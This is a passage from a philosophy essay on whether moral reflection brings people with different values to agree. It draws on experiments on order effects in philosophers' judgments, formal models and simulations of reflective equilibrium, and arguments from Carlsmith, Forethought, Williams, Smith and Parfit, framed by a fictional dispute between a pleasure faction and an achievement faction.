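Premise 2 would be easier to believe if reflection at least removed influences that everyone considers irrelevant, such as which of two examples a person heard first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on people who reflect about ethics for a living. They found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of examples affected professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's.

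The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. One was always Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

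Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to reflect. They read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case, and they couldn't answer until 15 seconds had passed. They took about twice as long as the others. On the first case, their median time was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the others.

Order affected ratings of Switch the most. People who saw it first rated it 3.2 on average, which is mildly good, while people who had just judged Push or Drop rated it 4.2, slightly worse than neutral. So order also affected whether people thought the two acts were morally equivalent.

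| Share rating the two cases the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The apparently larger shift among ethics specialists could be due to chance, since the difference between the two groups of philosophers fell just short of statistical significance. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that any kind of expertise helped. Philosophers who said they knew these problems well, or that they had held a stable opinion about them before the study, shifted about as much as everyone else.

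Reflection did change people's answers. Only 39 per cent of the reflecting group rated the two cases the same, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order in which people saw the cases affected their answers about as much in both groups.

The same participants chose between two plans for responding to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One plan would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the plans were described by how many would die, and 32 per cent when they were described by how many would be saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. Some psychologists defend this pattern because "200 will be saved" may suggest "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, partly because specialists would know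 that the numbers are meant to be exact.

This evidence is limited, because two minutes with a questionnaire are nothing like Miriam's years of reflection, and many people feel torn about the cases. Principles also seem steadier than verdicts about cases. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the examples in one order endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means as worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among those who saw them in the other order, 46 per cent did. In the follow-up the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect did not appear again. The researchers say they would still expect a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made these cases famous, to give the same answer in either order.

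But the main finding seems solid. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed it. Knight suggests that people seeking wide equilibrium can learn about such effects from psychology and compensate for them. Knowing about them doesn't seem to be enough, since philosophers familiar with framing effects showed them too. A better precaution would be for Miriam to go through her cases in several random orders, months apart, and set aside any judgment that changed with the order. If she hasn't done something like this, some of what survived may have done so because of the order in which she read her books.

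### If survival is what makes a value correct

Perhaps Miriam's argument can be rescued another way, by saying that a thing is valuable for her *because* she would value it after ideal reflection. Surviving good enough reflection would then make her value correct, rather than being evidence of some further fact about value.

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a difficulty for this view. I trust someone with good eyesight and an accurate watch to tell me the time because those things help her get right something that doesn't depend on her opinion. Philosophers who think that our responses create value can't explain their ideal conditions this way, because on their view a reflector has nothing independent to get right. They need some other reason to prefer the judgments of calm, informed people to those of angry or drunk ones. If value is independent of us, the preference makes sense,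 but someone still has to show that calm, informed people tend to get value right, which Miriam's second premise assumed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021). He had found the view attractive and still thinks it captures something, since people do ask what they would want if they understood a situation better. But a self with full information would need a mind far larger than any human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him his ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce among tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a bit like happiness, or perhaps like abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether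 galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become alien to him.

Another of his examples would fit the dispute between the two factions. Suppose a machine produces bliss, and people who spend time in it usually come out believing that such bliss is the highest good. Miriam learns that it would have this effect on her. Tom says she can't be fully informed about pleasure until she has tried it. She replies that it would addict her and that she would then call the addiction wisdom. They agree about what she would believe afterwards, so the prediction doesn't help them decide whether her ideal reflection includes using the machine.

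Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways to choose it. The first is to find a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks. Full information is the obvious candidate, but if knowing some of the facts doesn't tell Miriam how to weigh loyalty against pleasure, knowing all of them may not either. Her conclusion might also depend on the order in which she learned the facts. Any further requirement, such as empathy or calmness, seems to bring in its own value judgment.

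The second option is to use the procedure that the person actually favours. But she may not favour one, and if she does, it isn't obvious why her opinions about how to reflect should outrank her opinions about friendship. She might also be wrong about how to reflect. If her chosen method told her to give up all her friends, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

The third is to use the procedure that Miriam's idealized self would favour. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who that self is. Some procedures do produce a self who favours them, but bad procedures can do this too. A brainwasher who turned Miriam into a lover of paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing. She could try to escape the circle by having other versions of herself check every step, but she could always ask for more versions, more time, or someone to check the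 checkers.

Carlsmith grants that none of this may matter if every reasonable procedure leads to the same values, and later theories do use convergence to determine which values are correct. Without full convergence, a person's idealized selves could still agree on some things. Hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him even if his idealized selves disagree about much else. But he doubts that reflection always leads to one true answer. He thinks people have to choose what to value at some point, and they can choose to reject even an idealized self.

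### Taking small steps

Carlsmith still uses idealized selves, but as advisers he may consult and overrule. He imagines sending out a civilisation of ghostly copies of himself, with unlimited time to explore, argue and experiment, and listening to what they report. He trusts them most at first, while he can still understand them, and less as they become strange to him.

A reader who commented on the essay suggested a more practical version. "Good is what my idealized self would judge good" may be a poor definition, but it is a useful rule of thumb for people who are too busy fighting or averting catastrophe to think clearly. They needn't choose a perfect self all at once, but can take small steps, approving each one from where the last left them. An exhausted person can sleep before thinking about ethics, and will then probably be a better judge of what to do next. Factions at war can stop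 fighting before they discuss the purpose of life. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable version of the idea.

The reader also saw its limits. The first few steps are the easiest to justify because they remove the most obvious obstacles to thinking, but after that the hard questions return. Even an early step can favour one side of a person's character over another, or one group over another, just as a ceasefire favours whoever holds the most land when it begins.

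Another weakness of a chain of approvals is that it can end somewhere the person who started it would have rejected. A man at a party may think after each glass of wine that one more would be fine, though when he arrived sober he would have refused the last five. Miriam could guard against this by asking her original self to approve the destination as well as the next step, but then she could never arrive at a view that her original self can't yet appreciate. Reflection that takes her further from her original views may teach her more, but her original self's approval then gives less support for where she ends up.

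### What both factions could claim

Miriam's years of reflection have still done her some good. She probably has fewer principles that contradict each other, and fewer false beliefs about what achievement involves and what people give up for it. For instance, she no longer thinks that successful people are nearly always happy.

Tom can say the same. He used to think that people always know what will give them pleasure, but reading psychology changed his mind. He also believed both that only pleasure matters and that it is wrong to deceive a dying man to comfort him. He worked to reconcile these beliefs, and now thinks such deception is usually wrong because it damages trust and so leads to more misery later. His hedonism survived this reflection and is now more consistent.

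Even if surviving reflection is some evidence that a value is correct, both Miriam's and Tom's values survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct value has a 90 per cent chance of surviving reflection like theirs and a mistaken one has a 60 per cent chance. Miriam's result then raises the odds of her value over Tom's by a factor of 1.5. Tom's result lowers them by the same factor, so an observer who started at even odds should stay there.

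The observer would have learned more if one of their values had not survived reflection. If Miriam had found that her pity for the man surrounded by actors disappeared once she stopped imagining the day he finds out, Tom could have cited that as a reason to give her example less weight. She would have had to take it seriously, because it came from her own reflection. It wouldn't have proved hedonism, since she might have had other grounds for valuing real friendship. But neither of them had to report a result like that, because neither could find a factual error or contradiction underlying the central values of either faction.

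## Whether reflection brings different starting points together

Miriam and Tom reflected separately for years and still disagree about as much as when they began. But two people are too few to show what usually happens, and both may have stopped reflecting too early. With more time, most people might end up with the same values.

Kelly and McGrath, who imagined the calm believer in random killing, distinguish two kinds of convergence. *Intrapersonal* convergence means one person with a given starting point would reach the same outcome however her reflection went. *Interpersonal* convergence means several people with different starting points would reach the same outcome. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if Miriam could have become a hedonist by reading her books in a different order, even an exact copy of her might end up disagreeing with her.

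Whether reflection brings people together also depends on how much they have to agree on. Miriam and Tom both condemn cruelty, and they would probably still agree about that however long they reflected. But factions deciding what to do with the whole future need to agree on everything that makes one future much better than another, which includes far more than whether cruelty is wrong.

### Scoring an equilibrium

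For decades philosophers argued about convergence mostly from hunches, partly because nobody had said exactly when principles and judgments "fit together". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) defines this fit as a score that a computer can calculate.

Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negations of those sentences, and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she never accepts a sentence together with its own negation. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same list. C0 stands for the commitments she began with. The score is

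Z = αA·A(C,T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C|C0)

A is *account*, which measures how well her commitments match what her theory implies. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and by less when the theory implies something she hasn't yet accepted. S is *systematicity*, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. F is *faithfulness* to her starting commitments, which falls when she drops or reverses one of them but not when she adds new ones. The three weights, written α, add up to 1 and set how much each term counts.

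Each term has the form 1 − x², where x measures how far she falls short, so small failures reduce the term only slightly and large ones reduce it a lot. For account and faithfulness, x is the number of penalty points divided by the number of sentences under discussion, not counting negations. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.

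The person first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until neither choice changes. Her score can never go down, so she always stops somewhere, but this doesn't guarantee that everyone stops in the same place.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example that uses four sentences about killing and saving.

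- Judge: a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workmen.
- Principle: a person must let five people die if she can save them only by killing someone else.

Suppose Miriam begins by accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge. Principle implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table shows how three of her options score.

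| What Miriam does | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all three judgments as separate principles | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Adopts Principle without yet changing her judgments | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Adopts Principle and gives up Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

If she keeps all three judgments as principles, she also has to reject Principle, so her theory has three principles and implies four sentences, and S is 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75. If she adopts Principle instead, her theory has one principle and also implies four sentences, so S is 1. She then reverses her judgment about Switch, which changes one sentence in four and lowers F to 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.938. The total is 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.938, or 0.994, and no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher.

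So she gives up Switch, which many people find the easiest of the three judgments to accept. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose article the example simplifies, later rejected it too. But the model cannot record how strongly Miriam holds each judgment, and she gives up Switch only because it is the judgment that prevents a simple theory. Keeping all three judgments would be better than giving up Switch only if faithfulness counted more than four times as much as systematicity.

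In another example, from Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five judgments. Two rival principles each imply three of them, with one judgment in common. The principles contradict each other, so she can't adopt both. They do equally well, so the computer picks one at random, and she gives up two of her judgments either way. If Miriam's judgments were balanced like this between pleasure and achievement, chance would decide which faction she joined, and she would be equally coherent in either.

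### Twenty-six thousand reflections

Freivogel generated 13,000 random argument structures, each with seven sentences and between five and eight arguments. He gave each structure two random sets of starting commitments, which made 26,000 setups. He counted only outcomes that had the highest possible score and in which the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, because a defender of reflective equilibrium could blame any worse outcome on poor reflection. About half of the setups, 13,621, led to at least one such outcome.

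Of these starting points, 77 per cent led to exactly one outcome, so intrapersonal convergence was common but not guaranteed. Interpersonal convergence was much rarer. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one outcome, 648 (27 per cent) reached the same outcome.

Most pairs therefore failed to reach the same view, but they tended to move closer. Freivogel calls two positions compatible if somebody could accept everything in both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. He also measured similarity sentence by sentence, on a scale from 0 for people who contradict each other about everything to 1 for people who agree completely. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

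The rise in compatibility overstates how much reflection brought people together. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, and a self-contradictory position is compatible with nothing, so part of the rise came from people removing their own contradictions rather than moving closer to each other. Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. The similarity score is a better measure of convergence, and it rose only modestly.

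Freivogel ran the simulation with other weights as well.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs reaching the same outcome | Compatible pairs, before and after | Similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 |
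| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 |

Agreement was highest when systematicity counted most, and lowest when it counted least and people stayed close to where they began. Freivogel's explanation is that few theories are both simple and far-reaching, so people who insist on having one have few to choose from. Tom would welcome this, since "only pleasure matters" is about as simple as a theory of value can be. But Miriam could fairly ask why the truth about value should be simple.

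Some critics say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything, because there may be as many outcomes as starting points. Freivogel tested this on 30 argument structures by trying all 2,186 possible starting positions in each. In a typical structure, 870 starting positions led to outcomes that met his standard, but there were only 22 different outcomes among them. So reflection ruled out most combinations of views, but it didn't rule out any single view. In all 30 structures, every sentence was accepted in at least one of these outcomes and rejected in another, so people could reflect flawlessly and still end up on either side of a disagreement about any sentence.

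Freivogel replies that people who discover such a disagreement should treat it as a reason to keep revising. His simulated people never meet, so they can't do this. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views, but far from every possible view.

### Starting together and ending apart

People in Freivogel's simulation consider every sentence at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who consider cases one at a time, as philosophers usually do, and its results were worse for convergence.

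Each case in the model is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle has a paradigm case and a tolerance, which is how many features another case may differ in and still fall under the principle. The features could be, for instance, whether a life is pleasant, has real friends, accomplishes something, is free of deception and is freely chosen. Someone whose paradigm has all five features and whose tolerance is one would call six kinds of life good. The man surrounded by actors lacks both real friends and freedom from deception, so she would not call his life good even if it had the other three features.

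Suppose two sisters start with this principle, and both have the intuition that the man's life is good after all. One raises her tolerance to two differences and now accepts sixteen kinds of life. The other makes a life without real friends her new paradigm, which puts the man's life only one feature away, and she still accepts six kinds. Both have resolved the conflict reasonably, but after a single case they disagree about most of the lives that either would call good. They could also have ignored the intuition or postponed the case.

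Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people never reopen a case once they have accepted or rejected it. This guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, with all 32 cases sorted according to her principle. There are 128 equilibria in which the principle divides the cases, so two people who each reached one of these at random would match less than 1 per cent of the time. Each run had ten people, and the researchers counted how many different equilibria the group reached.

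When the ten began with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle reduced the divergence considerably but didn't eliminate it. People diverged more when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each intuition can conflict with a principle and two people can resolve the same conflict differently. People who mostly adjusted their tolerance had fewer options than people who mostly changed their paradigm, so they stayed closer together. But some lowered their tolerance so far that no case satisfied their principle, not even their own paradigm.

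Real intuitions may be more orderly than this. For instance, everyone might agree that a life without real friends never seems good. Baumgaertner and Lassiter tested this possibility by tying intuitions to a particular feature. This helped bring different starting points together when people had intuitions about only a few cases, but made no noticeable difference once they had intuitions about more than roughly one case in ten.

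People converged most when they shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts and a ranking of the features by importance, had the same number of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. They then often reached only a few equilibria, and sometimes just one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common. A shared order alone would be hard to arrange, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affects even professional philosophers' judgments.

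Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so real people should find it harder. That seems right about one person reaching an equilibrium, but less clear about several people reaching the same one, because the rule against reopening cases makes early accidents permanent. If the sisters could reconsider the man's life after twenty more cases, one of them might undo the change that separated them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also expect people to converge more if they talk to each other, as judges do when they follow precedent, but they didn't model this.

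The two models probably give different impressions of convergence because the people in Freivogel's model prefer simple theories, and few theories are simple. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, every principle has the same form, so people aren't drawn to any particular one.

### What the simulations leave out

Real disputes are much bigger than these. Freivogel mentions a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the question of how cautious people should be about uncertain dangers. It involves more than a hundred sentences. A hundred sentences allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ positions, which is far too many for a computer to check, and many more opportunities for ties.

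Freivogel's paired reflectors also have more in common than Miriam and Tom do. The reflectors accept the same arguments as valid and give the same weights to account, systematicity and faithfulness. Miriam and Tom disagree about how much intuitions should count, so they disagree about how to reflect as well as what to value. The simulation does not include disagreement about how to reflect.

A more basic limitation is that the sentences and cases in both models are only symbols. The simulated people never experience a thirty-year friendship or become bored with constant pleasure. The simulations can therefore show how far people come to agree by making their views coherent, but not whether people who thought about friendship for long enough would come to value it because of what friendship itself is like.

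### The case for drifting apart

Forethought argues that even real reflection, with all the time and information people could want, probably wouldn't lead nearly everyone to the same values. It describes reflection as at least partly a *random walk*, a path in which each step goes in a random direction. If two people start at the same spot and take random one-metre steps, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps each and about 140 metres apart after 10,000. A random walk doesn't bring together people who start apart either. If they start 30 metres apart, they will typically be about 33 metres apart after 100 steps each.

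If people kept facing choices where they had no reason to go one way rather than another, as the two sisters did, reflection would resemble a random walk, and more of it would produce more disagreement. Forethought expects advanced technology to make this worse, because people could change their own minds and natures in very different ways and spend the equivalent of millions of years reflecting.

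People agree about a lot today, but some of that agreement exists because dissenters face pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a religious practice until the US government put it under heavy pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This agreement is real, but it doesn't show that Mormons and non-Mormons would have reached the same view if each had reflected on marriage without outside pressure.

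The spread of liberal and democratic values over the past two centuries looks like better evidence, but Forethought suggests other explanations for it. These values may suit industrial economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could stop once machines do the work. Trade and the fear of war may also have pushed countries to become more alike. People who grew up with modern values will also naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction.

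Forethought's other main argument concerns *free parameters*, the settings that a theory of value leaves open. Suppose that everyone, after long reflection, becomes a classical utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine can have it, and which experiences contain the most of it. There may be vast numbers of possible experiences that no human has had. If nothing in the experiences themselves determines how good they are, Forethought sees no reason for different people to pick the same ones.

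If everyone came to agree with Miriam, just as much would remain unsettled. They might agree that achievement matters but disagree about whether a failed proof counts, whether the second person to climb a mountain has achieved as much as the first, and how much misery an achievement is worth. They might also want different achievements, so that a future full of mountaineers would disappoint people who wanted mathematicians. These disagreements add up quickly. Suppose a theory must answer fifty independent questions, and any two people who reflect have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each one. They would agree on 45 on average, but they would agree on all fifty only about once in two hundred times.

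The method of reflection also leaves people to decide how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from where they began. The weights in Beisbart and colleagues' formula are a small version of the same problem. In Freivogel's simulation, changing them raised the share of pairs that reached the same outcome from 15 to 34 per cent. Both people in each pair always used the same weights, but Miriam and Tom would first have to agree on a set.

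Forethought grants that agreement is more likely if there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, because those facts might guide people who started with very different views. But most people might find the truth so strange that they would refuse to act on it, or would rather not learn it.

How damaging this is depends on how precise the agreement has to be. If the target is narrow, as Forethought thinks, matching on 45 out of fifty settings may be close to failure. Settling the dispute between the pleasure faction and the achievement faction requires much less precision. People could all come to accept that real friendship matters for its own sake while still disagreeing about many details, and this agreement would settle whether pleasure is the only thing that matters.

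### The case for a basin of attraction

In mathematics, a *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process leads to the same end, just as rain falling anywhere in a river's basin drains into the same river. If moral reflection has a broad basin, people can start with quite different values, make some mistakes along the way and still end up with much the same values.

*A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a post on an online AI alignment forum, draws the idea from AI researcher Paul Christiano's writing about how AI systems build their successors. A system with a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences will tend to pass the distortion on, and later systems may add their own. A *corrigible* system (roughly, one that helps its overseer correct it) would try to build successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, even if its own copy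 was imperfect, so its errors would tend to shrink.

People might reflect in a similarly self-correcting way. Miriam will keep her mistakes if she cares only about defending her present view of achievement, but if she wants to find out what is worth pursuing, she has a reason to look for them, including mistakes in how she looks. It is probably harder to be badly wrong about broad habits of thought, such as listening to critics and checking predictions, than about particular values. Good habits could therefore lead people with quite different values in the same direction.

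Even a weak pull towards a common centre would bring two random walkers close together. Suppose that before each random step of one metre, both walkers move 1 per cent of the way towards that centre. After a few thousand steps they will typically be about ten metres apart, whether they began 30 metres apart or 300. Whether reflection brings different starting points together therefore depends on whether it exerts a similar pull, and whether the remaining distance is small enough to count as agreement.

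One reason to expect reflection to bring people's values closer together is that people are so alike. Nearly all of them feel pain, love their children, resent being cheated and dislike being lonely. People also seem to make moral progress that their former selves would recognise. Someone who once laughed at a disabled classmate can usually say what he had failed to see, and could have explained it to his younger self. And most of us would take it seriously if an honest and very intelligent person disagreed with us on a moral question after learning everything we know about it and thinking about it for years longer. Few people would defer to her in the same way about whether coffee tastes better than tea. These habits make more sense if moral reflection tends to lead people toward similar views.

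Another reason is that any group of beings that live together and can hurt or help each other will do better with rules against theft and violence and some way of keeping promises. Camera-like eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates because both faced the problem of seeing. Societies that face the same problems of living together might likewise arrive at similar moral rules.

But this argument may explain agreement about means better than agreement about ends. A society that wants above all to make paperclips and one that wants above all to make staples would probably both forbid stealing, because theft disrupts production. Reflection would still never make either society care about the other's product. Similarly, social life has led Miriam and Tom to agree that it is usually wrong to deceive a dying man, but they hold different values that lead them to this rule.

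Shared human nature is a better reason to expect convergence, because it might affect what people value for its own sake. Forethought considers three possibilities: that hardly anyone would converge, that humans would mostly converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, and that a wide range of minds would converge. Forethought thinks the second, which many people believe, is the least likely, because what humans have in common is too vague to pick out one exact ideal, and anything in the world that could pick one out would probably guide other minds too.

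This is a good argument about exact ideals, but it is weaker against a rougher kind of convergence. If human beings have evolved to need company, many of them may go on valuing real friendship for its own sake after any amount of thought, even if a solitary alien never would. But human beings have also evolved to want pleasure, so human nature could easily leave most people caring about both factions' values, in different proportions. Tom would then be wrong about what most people come to value, but people would still disagree about how much pleasure to give up for friendship.

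Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, thinks it almost certainly false that everyone who wanted to do the most moral or altruistic thing would reach the same view under ideal conditions. He does expect some convergence, and he thinks people have reason to reflect even if others would reach different views. The doubt also applies to a single person. If small accidents during reflection could lead Miriam to many different values, it isn't clear that there is any one thing she would value after reflecting ideally.

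## What agreement after reflection would show

Reflection probably would not bring people with different values to agree, but suppose it did. The pleasure and achievement factions run their exercise with a thousand people, and after reflecting, nine hundred agree with Miriam that real friendship is worth having apart from any pleasure it brings. Tom checks the records and finds no cheating. He can accept this result and still ask whether it is evidence that Miriam is right. His answer will depend on what he thinks makes a value correct, and on how likely he thinks so many people would be to agree even if she were wrong.

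### Three readings of one result

*Moral realists* believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. For a realist, the agreement of the nine hundred is a sign of the truth, but it can mislead. They are like surveyors who have measured a mountain and got the same height. The mountain's height doesn't depend on their measurements, and they could all be wrong if they bought their instruments from the same careless maker.

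*The Moral Problem* (Michael Smith, 1994) ties agreement more closely to correctness. Smith holds that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He adds that people who argue about reasons assume that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. On this view, Miriam is right only if every fully rational person would want real friendship for its own sake. Their agreement would make friendship valuable, rather than just being evidence that it is.

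The nine hundred aren't fully rational, so their answers are only evidence of what fully rational people would want. Smith's theory requires all fully rational people to agree, and Tom still disagrees. If somebody can show him a mistake in his reasoning, his disagreement doesn't count against Miriam. If he has made no mistake, there is no fact about friendship for either of them to be right about, however many people agree with her. She can't say that his mistake is failing to want friendship, because the agreement was meant to settle whether that is a mistake.

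On a third view, the agreement only reveals something the reflectors have in common. Most people like sweet food, and most would probably still like it after years of thought. Cats can't taste sugar, but nobody thinks they are missing a truth about how good it is. Likewise, the thousand reflectors may have discovered a fact about human beings. Tom could still use that fact. He is human too, so he might expect to value friendship one day, though he would have to decide whether to care about that now.

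Agreement among nine hundred out of a thousand reflectors would fit all three views. A wider range of reflectors, including the aliens and AI systems that Forethought considers, would help distinguish between the views. If creatures with no shared ancestry or culture all came to value friendship, something outside them would probably be responsible. Perhaps the arguments for one view of what is valuable really are stronger, or perhaps whoever has an experience can recognise its goodness, which would support Tom's view if the experience were bliss.

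### Williams on science and ethics

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Bernard Williams thought that agreement on general ethical claims could not be a sign of independent truth in the way scientific agreement can. He allowed that human beings might all come to share an ethical outlook, but he judged the significance of agreement by its best explanation. When scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the answer represents how things are. He saw no hope of explaining agreement about what is right or good in that way.

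Williams gives "how things are" a definite meaning by describing an *absolute conception* of the world, one that any competent investigators could reach, however different from us they were. It might include mass and electric charge, but it wouldn't include green, because creatures with different eyes might have no such concept. Williams doesn't deny that people know grass is green. Science can explain how they know it by describing light, leaves and eyes, and the same explanation shows why some observers get colours wrong. People who learn this explanation can still trust their eyes about colour.

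Williams points to ethical concepts such as "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude", which describe people and actions and also give reasons to act. People who share such a concept can apply it correctly or incorrectly, so they can know, for example, that a certain man was a coward. If they ask why they have this concept when other societies have different ones, history and social science may explain how it helps them find their way around their society. But every working society has concepts that do that, so the explanation doesn't show that theirs is a good way to live. To decide that, they would have to do more ethical thinking.

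If Williams is right, we might fully explain why the nine hundred came to value friendship by citing their childhoods, their evolution and the books they read, without mentioning that friendship is valuable. Miriam would also lack what he calls a theory of error, a general account of why people like Tom go wrong that doesn't simply assume they are wrong. Nagel similarly required a non-circular explanation of an opponent's mistake.

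Hilary Putnam questions how much should depend on the absolute conception. He points out in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* that physics can't define supply and demand, yet economics has laws about them. Williams could answer that an ideal physics would still explain why economists see the world as they do, just as optics explains why a woman looks tiny to a man watching her from a hilltop. But nobody has this explanation for economics either, and few people conclude from its absence that economists can't discover anything.

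Mathematics may be a better comparison for Miriam. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that people reliably discover mathematical truths even though numbers don't cause anything, including our beliefs about them. If moral facts don't cause anything either, that alone can't prevent people from discovering them. Williams thinks mathematics differs from morality in an important way, because every consistent piece of mathematics belongs to the subject, even if it is dull. For example, Euclid's geometry and a geometry in which parallel lines meet are both good mathematics. Miriam's values and Tom's may each be consistent too, but they conflict over what to do with the future.

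Heal, in *Ethics and the Absolute Conception*, calls Williams's case against rational convergence in ethics importantly unclear and incomplete. It does seem incomplete in at least one way. Williams says he can't see any convincing account of how ethical thought could track an independent truth. This is a fair challenge to Miriam, but it doesn't prove that no such account exists.

Williams also leaves room for a more modest kind of objectivity. People might study human needs and motives and discover which sort of life is best for human beings. They would then converge mainly in how they lived and what they wanted, and their beliefs would converge only as a result. Miriam and Tom could both contribute to this research. Williams doubts that it would settle much, since human beings can excel in many ways that don't fit together in one life, and Aristotle's list of virtues is very different from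 any list people would make today.

### Parfit's prediction

Derek Parfit was much more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011) he predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. This was important to him because he believed that we can recognise moral truths by thinking. If careful people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise such truths.

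Parfit supported his prediction by trying to reconcile three traditions that most philosophers treat as rivals. Kantians ask which principles everyone could will to be universal laws, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best. Parfit argued that the best versions of all three support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. He had also pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics is a very young subject, so current disagreement needn't last.

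Susan Wolf objected, in a comment printed in *On What Matters*, that the three traditions may each contain a different insight worth keeping. Parfit had also revised the theories considerably before they agreed. If an editor rewrites three witness statements until they match, the match is better evidence of what the editor did than of what happened at the crime. Parfit would reply that he revised each theory for reasons its own defenders should accept. He may be right, but then his case rests more on those reasons than on the agreement.

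The conditions in Parfit's prediction raise a further problem. If Tom goes on disagreeing with everyone else, a defender of Parfit can say that something must be distorting Tom's judgment, or that he isn't using the same concepts. Parfit himself came to think that Williams, who rejected his view of reasons, didn't have the concept of a reason that Parfit was using, so they hadn't really disagreed. This might be true, but Parfit's prediction can fail only if people can identify distortions and differences of concept without first checking who disagrees.

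### How far one result should move an observer

Suppose an observer accepts, against Williams, that agreement can be a sign that a value is correct. To decide how strong a sign it is, she needs two probabilities: the chance that people would have agreed with Miriam if Miriam is right, and the chance that they would have done so if Miriam is wrong. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. The observer multiplies her original odds that Miriam is right by this ratio to get her new odds.

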